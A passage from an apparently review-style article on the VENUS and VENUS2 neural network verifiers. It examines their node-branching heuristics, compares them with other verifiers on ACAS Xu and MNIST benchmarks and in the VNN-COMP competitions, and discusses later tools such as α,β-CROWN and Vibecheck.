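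| Random choice of node | 25 solved, 4.3 s (+52%) | 23 solved, 712 s (+86%) | 18 solved, 1,105 s (+82%) |
| New graph for every split | 25 solved, 6.6 s (+137%) | 24 solved, 472 s (+23%) | 17 solved, 1,097 s (+81%) |
| Single thread | 25 solved, 6.0 s (+116%) | 24 solved, 501 s (+31%) | 21 solved, 1,154 s (+91%) |

Two of the four-layer percentages differ from those in IJCAI's web version of the paper, which gives 48% for random choice and 4.40% for a single thread. Those figures don't match the times beside them but would fit a standard time of about 480 seconds, so they may come from an earlier run.

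Choosing nodes by degree clearly helped on the larger networks. The six-layer figures probably understate the benefit, because the time limit stopped the unsolved problems at 30 minutes. The two-layer result is weaker evidence, because VENUS2 seems to have started branching on only two of those 25 problems.

Reusing the graph was just as important. Building a new graph for every split kept the degrees up to date, but it did about as badly as choosing nodes at random on the six-layer network and worse than that on the two-layer network. The heuristic therefore helps on these networks only if VENUS2 can apply it with little computation.

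The choice of node explains only part of VENUS2's improvement over VENUS. In the same experiments, VENUS solved 3 of the 25 six-layer problems, while VENUS2 solved 18 with random choices and all 25 with its normal ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes, which could include splitting on nodes before calling Gurobi, fixing the nodes that depend on them, and computing tighter bounds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio did not test these separately.

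### Other ways to choose a node

VENUS2 builds its dependency graph from the network and the input range, but not the property. For an image of a 7, all nine robustness queries start with the same graph, so VENUS2 would choose the same first node for each. That node may fix many others but have little effect on whether "7" scores higher than "1".

Most other methods take the property into account. BaBSR, a rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates how much splitting on each node would improve the bound on the property and chooses the node with the largest estimate. DEEPSPLIT, which Henriksen and Lomuscio published at the same conference as VENUS2, also counts a split's partial effects on later nodes, weighted by how much each of those nodes affects the property.

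*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes a method that starts from the false counterexample the relaxation produces and looks for the nodes responsible for it. In the paper's example, two nodes have the same effect on the output, but one's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and the other's from −4 to 4. If the false counterexample gives them pre-activations of 8 and 0, the relaxation overestimates the first node's output by 1 and the second's by 2. Splitting on the second node therefore removes more of the error, even though the first has a wider range.

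The recent method most similar to VENUS2's rule is lookahead branching. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test splits on a shortlist of nodes before choosing one. They borrowed the idea from solvers for logic problems, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio had also named as related to their own method. Working in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, Davis and colleagues simulate two levels of splits for each of ten candidates, recompute the bounds, and count how many nodes become stable. This can detect effects that pass through a middle layer without fixing any node there, which VENUS2's tests miss.

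They also score the counts differently. If a split fixes p nodes in one branch and q in the other, its score is

p × q / (p + q + 1)

A split that fixes nine nodes in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. VENUS2's degree would be the same for both, because it adds the numbers of nodes fixed in the two branches. With 20 other unstable nodes, the uneven split leaves 2^11 + 2^19 = 526,336 configurations and the even one leaves 2 × 2^15 = 65,536, about an eighth as many.

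Davis and colleagues used lookahead for the first five levels of the search and then returned to one of two existing rules, BaBSR or Marabou's own pseudo-impact rule. The table shows the number of problems solved within 30 minutes:

| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (regions defined by node states) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
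| NN4Sys (networks for computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The headline gain of 57% comes from NAP. On the MNIST networks with 256 nodes per layer, which have the same shapes as those Kouvaros and Lomuscio used, lookahead changed the total by −3 to +6 out of 500.

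Lookahead has the same overhead problem as VENUS2. On one easy problem, it raised the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

Davis and colleagues scored each split in α,β-CROWN by how much it tightened bounds rather than by how many nodes it fixed. α,β-CROWN's standard rule, Filtered Smart Branching, already simulates one split for each node on a shortlist. Looking two levels ahead solved two more problems across six image networks. It also reduced average times by 8% to 22% on problems that needed a full search and where the property held.

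Davis and colleagues suggest future work that uses dependencies between nodes. They cite neither VENUS paper, although two of them had helped compare BICCOS with VENUS2 in 2024.

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) took up that suggestion the same month, also without citing VENUS. They build a graph very similar to VENUS2's, with two points for each unstable node and arrows showing what each state forces, including the reversed dependencies. They find the arrows by fixing each node in each state and recomputing the bounds across the network. They then use the graph to close branches that contain contradictions and to shorten cuts like those of BICCOS.

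Adding this to Marabou raised the number of ACAS Xu properties it proved from 99 to 124, and the number of MNIST properties from 102 to 137. Adding it to α,β-CROWN let that verifier prove between one and four more properties on each of four benchmarks. Building and updating the graph took 19% of Marabou's running time on MNIST, but no more than 6% of α,β-CROWN's on any benchmark. VENUS2 used the graph mainly to decide which node to split on, but Davis and Wu do not use it for that.

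## How VENUS compares with other verifiers

Both VENUS papers report large speed-ups over the complete verifiers of their day. The evidence comes from a small number of fully connected ReLU networks:

| Networks | Inputs | Hidden ReLU nodes | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 networks | 5 | 300 (6 layers of 50) | 172 in 2020, 186 in 2021 |
| MNIST, 2020 paper | 784 | 1,024 (2 layers of 512) | 100 images, radius 0.05 |
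| CIFAR-10, 2020 paper | 3,072 | 2,048 (1,024, then 512 twice) | 100 images, radius 0.01 |
| MNIST, 2021 paper, 3 networks | 784 | 512, 1,024 or 1,536 (2, 4 or 6 layers of 256) | 25 images per network, radii 0.02 and 0.05 |

ACAS Xu comes with ten safety properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives the 186 problems.

### The 2020 results

Botoeva and colleagues compared VENUS with NSVerify, Neurify and Marabou on a four-core desktop computer. They allowed one hour per query and, in principle, 24 hours per benchmark. Each entry below gives the number of queries solved and the total time in seconds, including time spent on unsolved queries.

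| Verifier | MNIST (100) | CIFAR-10 (100) | ACAS Xu (172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENUS | 100, 5,953 s | 100, 857 s | 170, 19,643 s |
| NSVerify | 95, 26,907 s | 100, 6,899 s | 6, 86,400 s |
| Neurify | 65, 126,007 s | 76, 87,178 s | 167, 23,629 s |
| Marabou | 0, 86,400 s | 0, 86,400 s | 156, 140,917 s |

VENUS solved the most queries on MNIST and ACAS Xu and tied with NSVerify on CIFAR-10. The paper's introduction claims speed-ups of at least a factor of ten, which the results only partly support. Across three rivals and three benchmarks, VENUS took less than a tenth of the rival's total time in five of nine comparisons. In all five, the rival left at least 24 queries unsolved, so the speed-up depends heavily on how much time each unsolved query counts for.

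On MNIST, Neurify ran out of memory on 35 queries. Botoeva and colleagues counted each as a full hour, which accounts for 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds. VENUS's 21-fold lead therefore comes mostly from counting Neurify's failures at the time limit, and a half-hour limit would have roughly halved it. The 102-fold lead on CIFAR-10 has the same cause, since 24 unsolved queries account for 86,400 of Neurify's 87,178 seconds.

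One of the five ratios also doesn't match the table it appears in. The paper reports that VENUS is 30.8 times faster than NSVerify on ACAS Xu, but the two total times give a ratio of 4.4. The larger figure seems to come from counting an hour for every query NSVerify did not solve, including those it never reached within the 24-hour limit.

The paper also gives average times on the queries that the three most successful tools all solved, which avoids the problem of timeouts:

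| Benchmark | Shared queries | VENUS | Neurify | Third tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63 | 9.10 s | 0.11 s | NSVerify, 39.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 76 | 7.36 s | 10.24 s | NSVerify, 45.5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 152 | 36.4 s | 16.8 s | Marabou, 498 s |

Neurify was about 80 times faster than VENUS on the shared MNIST queries and about twice as fast on ACAS Xu. These averages favour Neurify because they leave out every query it failed to solve. VENUS solved the other 37 MNIST images in an average of 145 seconds each, while Neurify solved only two of them. Botoeva and colleagues acknowledge that Neurify was the quickest at finding counterexamples.

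NSVerify is a better baseline for judging VENUS's new techniques because it also turns the network into an integer program. VENUS was 8 times as fast on CIFAR-10, where both tools solved every image, so timeouts did not affect the comparison. On MNIST it was 4.5 times as fast. In the ablation on the same 100 MNIST images, VENUS with the big-M encoding alone took half of NSVerify's time, probably in large part because its bounds are tighter. Adding the cuts and input splitting reduced the time by a further factor of 2.3.

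Dependency analysis was off for the ACAS Xu benchmark, so that result is not evidence for it. VENUS's total was 1.2 times better than Neurify's only because VENUS solved three more queries. Botoeva and colleagues also set Neurify's thread limit to two but gave VENUS four workers, which may have helped VENUS.

A separate experiment varied the perturbation radius on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.2. VENUS averaged less than 90 seconds per image at every radius and was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07. Proofs are easier at small radii because the bounds are tight, and counterexamples are easier to find at large radii because the network is usually not robust. The main MNIST test, at 0.05, was therefore close to the hardest setting for VENUS.

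### The 2021 results

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* compared VENUS2 with seven tools on the same model of four-core processor, with a 30-minute limit per problem. VENUS2 solved all 336 problems. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293. It is a verifier from Stony Brook University that passes geometric sets of possible values through the network layer by layer.

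The table gives problems solved and average times for four of the tools. VeriNet is another verifier from the Imperial group, based on symbolic intervals.

| Problems | VENUS2 | nnenum | VeriNet | VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186, 11.3 s | 186, 1.8 s | not run | 184, 123 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 (25) | 25, 0.3 s | 25, 1.7 s | 25, 50 s | 25, 0.6 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 (25) | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 19 s | 22, 216 s | 25, 5.5 s |
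| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 (25) | 25, 4.3 s | 24, 97 s | 20, 360 s | 24, 84 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 (25) | 25, 383 s | 6, 1,268 s | 15, 1,080 s | 3, 1,603 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 (25) | 25, 121 s | 21, 293 s | 16, 648 s | 9, 1,112 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 (25) | 25, 606 s | 6, 1,271 s | 8, 1,238 s | 3, 1,595 s |

The abstract claims "145% performance gains" over the state of the art. This figure comes from the paper's average times over all 336 problems, 96.6 seconds for VENUS2 and 237.0 for nnenum. So nnenum took 145% longer than VENUS2, which means VENUS2 took 59% less time. Averaging the rows gives lower times, 89 and 220 seconds, but almost the same ratio.

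The 50 problems on the four- and six-layer networks at radius 0.05 account for 88% of the difference in total time and include 38 of the 43 extra problems VENUS2 solved. On ACAS Xu, which makes up more than half of the test, nnenum was six times faster. The 145% figure averages over these very different results, so another mix of problems would have changed it.

The 50 hard problems are still strong evidence for VENUS2. It solved all of them, while nnenum solved 12 and VeriNet 23. These problems require a lot of branching, which VENUS2 was designed to improve.

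In IJCAI's web version of the paper, the totals for five of the other tools do not match the sums of their rows. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, has a printed total of 171, but its rows add up to 190. The error is probably in the entry of 22 solved problems on the four-layer network at 0.05, where ERAN's average time was 1,688 seconds. An entry of 3 would fit both the average and the total. The totals for VENUS2 and nnenum are correct sums of their rows, so the main comparison is unaffected.

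The original VENUS solved all 100 images on the 2020 MNIST network, which has 1,024 hidden nodes in two layers. With the same number of nodes in four layers and the same radius, it solved only 3 of 25. The time limit was half as long and the networks were trained separately, but depth probably explains most of the drop, because bounds get looser with each layer. The number of nodes is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, since VENUS needed less than nine seconds per image on the much larger CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.01.

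Kouvaros and Lomuscio also report that VENUS2 is weaker on easier problems. Within the first 100 seconds, nnenum and VeriNet each solved more MNIST problems than VENUS2 did. They attribute this to VENUS2's overhead in building dependency graphs and integer programs. A shorter time limit would therefore probably hurt VENUS2.

### The competitions of 2020 and 2021

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020 as a friendly event without rankings, in which each team tested its own tool. The Imperial group entered VENUS and VeriNet and supplied the three MNIST networks that Kouvaros and Lomuscio later used. SAIL (2020), the group's own announcement, describes both tools as among the best on several benchmarks, but the teams used different computers, so their times are hard to compare.

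*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* ranks VENUS2 seventh of twelve tools, with 189 points against 780 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines of about equal cost, with or without a graphics processor.

Part of the gap arose because VENUS2 could not attempt every benchmark. It entered three of the nine, the only ones made up entirely of fully connected ReLU networks. The others included convolutional networks, pooling layers and other activation functions. The third benchmark it entered, NN4Sys, contains networks that predict a record's position in a database.

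Each benchmark score is a percentage of the best tool's points, which include small bonuses for speed. Adding up the scores on VENUS2's three benchmarks gives a fairer comparison:

| Verifier | ACAS Xu solved (186) | MNIST solved (90) | NN4Sys solved | Sum of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 70 | 75 | 290.7 |
| VeriNet | 185 | 60 | 71 | 271.6 |
| OVAL | 185 | 58 | 60 | 248.6 |
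| ERAN | 171 | 56 | 71 | 243.7 |
| VENUS2 | 184 | 47 | 35 | 189.2 |
| nnenum | 185 | 47 | not entered | 166.3 |
| Marabou | 183 | 54 | not entered | 164.6 |
| Debona | 126 | 59 | 46 | 146.0 |

VENUS2 comes fifth on this measure, so its narrow scope lowered its rank by only two places. It was close to the leaders on ACAS Xu but well behind them on the other two.

The MNIST result is the surprising one, because the networks were the same three on which VENUS2 had solved every problem in its paper. In the competition it solved 52% and only tied with nnenum. Several differences could explain this:

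- **Time limits.** The competition allowed two minutes for the two-layer network and five for the others, compared with 30 minutes in the paper. VENUS2 had averaged 383 and 606 seconds on the deeper networks at radius 0.05, so many of those problems would have timed out.
- **Radii.** The competition used 0.03 and 0.05, whereas half of the paper's problems had a radius of 0.02 and were considerably easier.
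- **Hardware.** VENUS2 ran on an ordinary processor. α,β-CROWN, ERAN and OVAL used graphics processors, and the organisers note that tools using them generally did better.
- **Opponents.** The paper did not test α,β-CROWN or OVAL. VeriNet had also improved since the version in the paper, and now included DEEPSPLIT.

The time limits probably mattered most, because VENUS2 started slowly on easy problems. Given half an hour, it could finish hard problems that several rivals could not, but it was not competitive when it had five minutes. A half-hour wait is practical for someone certifying a single controller, but not for someone checking thousands of images.

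α,β-CROWN's lead on MNIST does not show that integer programming was the wrong approach. Its developers also used Gurobi on these networks, but only to tighten the bounds on as many individual nodes as time allowed, whereas VENUS2 relied on Gurobi to finish the search.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

VENUS2 had one mismatched result in 2021, meaning that its answer differed from that of every other tool that solved the problem. Its NN4Sys score of 250 shows that the mismatch occurred there, since its 35 correct answers at 10 points each would have given 350 without the 100-point penalty. VENUS2 may still have been right, because tools did not yet have to supply a counterexample and the organisers could not check which answer was correct. Marabou had 26 mismatches and Debona 14, while α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, ERAN and OVAL had none.

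Rounding is one possible cause of such errors. VENUS2 used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which does not guarantee that rounding errors only loosen the computed bounds. ERAN was the only entrant that offered this guarantee, and its calculations could take up to 64 times as long as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN's guarantee did not cover the linear-programming solver. VENUS2 gets its final answers from such a solver, so careful rounding in its own bound calculations would not have ruled out wrong answers caused by rounding.

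The competition has since become stricter. Ladner and colleagues report that, under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts as proof only if its input lies exactly within the allowed range and the network's computed output breaks the property with no tolerance. A tool still gets its points if the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise a tool that called the network safe. The 2026 benchmarks also included SAT ReLU, whose correct answers are known in advance, and SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. VENUS2 was not entered in 2025 or 2026, so the competition did not test it on either benchmark in those years.

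### How much depends on the solver's settings

VENUS's running time also depends on Gurobi's settings. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022) reduced VENUS's CPU time by average factors of 10.3, 7.26 and 2.97 on three benchmarks by tuning only those settings. The largest of these gains exceeds VENUS's 8-fold lead over NSVerify on CIFAR-10. A comparison between two verifiers that use Gurobi can therefore partly reflect how well each team configured it.

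### The field since 2021

VENUS is not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), or the thirteen ranked in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while Vibecheck solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook, including nnenum's creator Stanley Bak, built Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

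ACAS Xu is now close to solved as a benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems under the same 116-second limit as in 2021, when VENUS2 solved 184. That result would still be respectable today, although the hardware has changed.

Other verifiers are now tested on larger and more varied networks than those in the VENUS papers. The CIFAR-10 network from 2020 in those papers has about 3.9 million weights. The 2026 benchmarks included vision transformers, object detectors and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone exaggerates the progress, because some of the problems for that classifier allow only one pixel to change. The best tools still fail on some problems with much smaller networks. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 robustness problems in a new set chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty.

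These tools still use integer programming, but mainly as one component among several. Vibecheck combines it with bound calculations and its own search on graphics processors. Bright, a new verifier by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva, searches with fast bound calculations and can pass some subproblems to an integer-programming solver. Botoeva, now at the University of Kent, was first author on the 2020 VENUS paper. Bright's design makes it easy to add new branching rules, and it came seventh in 2026 while still under development.

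Kouvaros and Lomuscio released VENUS2's code on GitHub, along with a separate copy for reproducing the 2021 competition results. Running it requires a Gurobi licence. VENUS2's published tests cover only fully connected ReLU networks, a category that excludes most modern vision systems but includes small controllers like those in ACAS Xu. In 2020, Botoeva and colleagues wrote that verification still fell short of what "industry-strength models" required and that this was unlikely to change soon.
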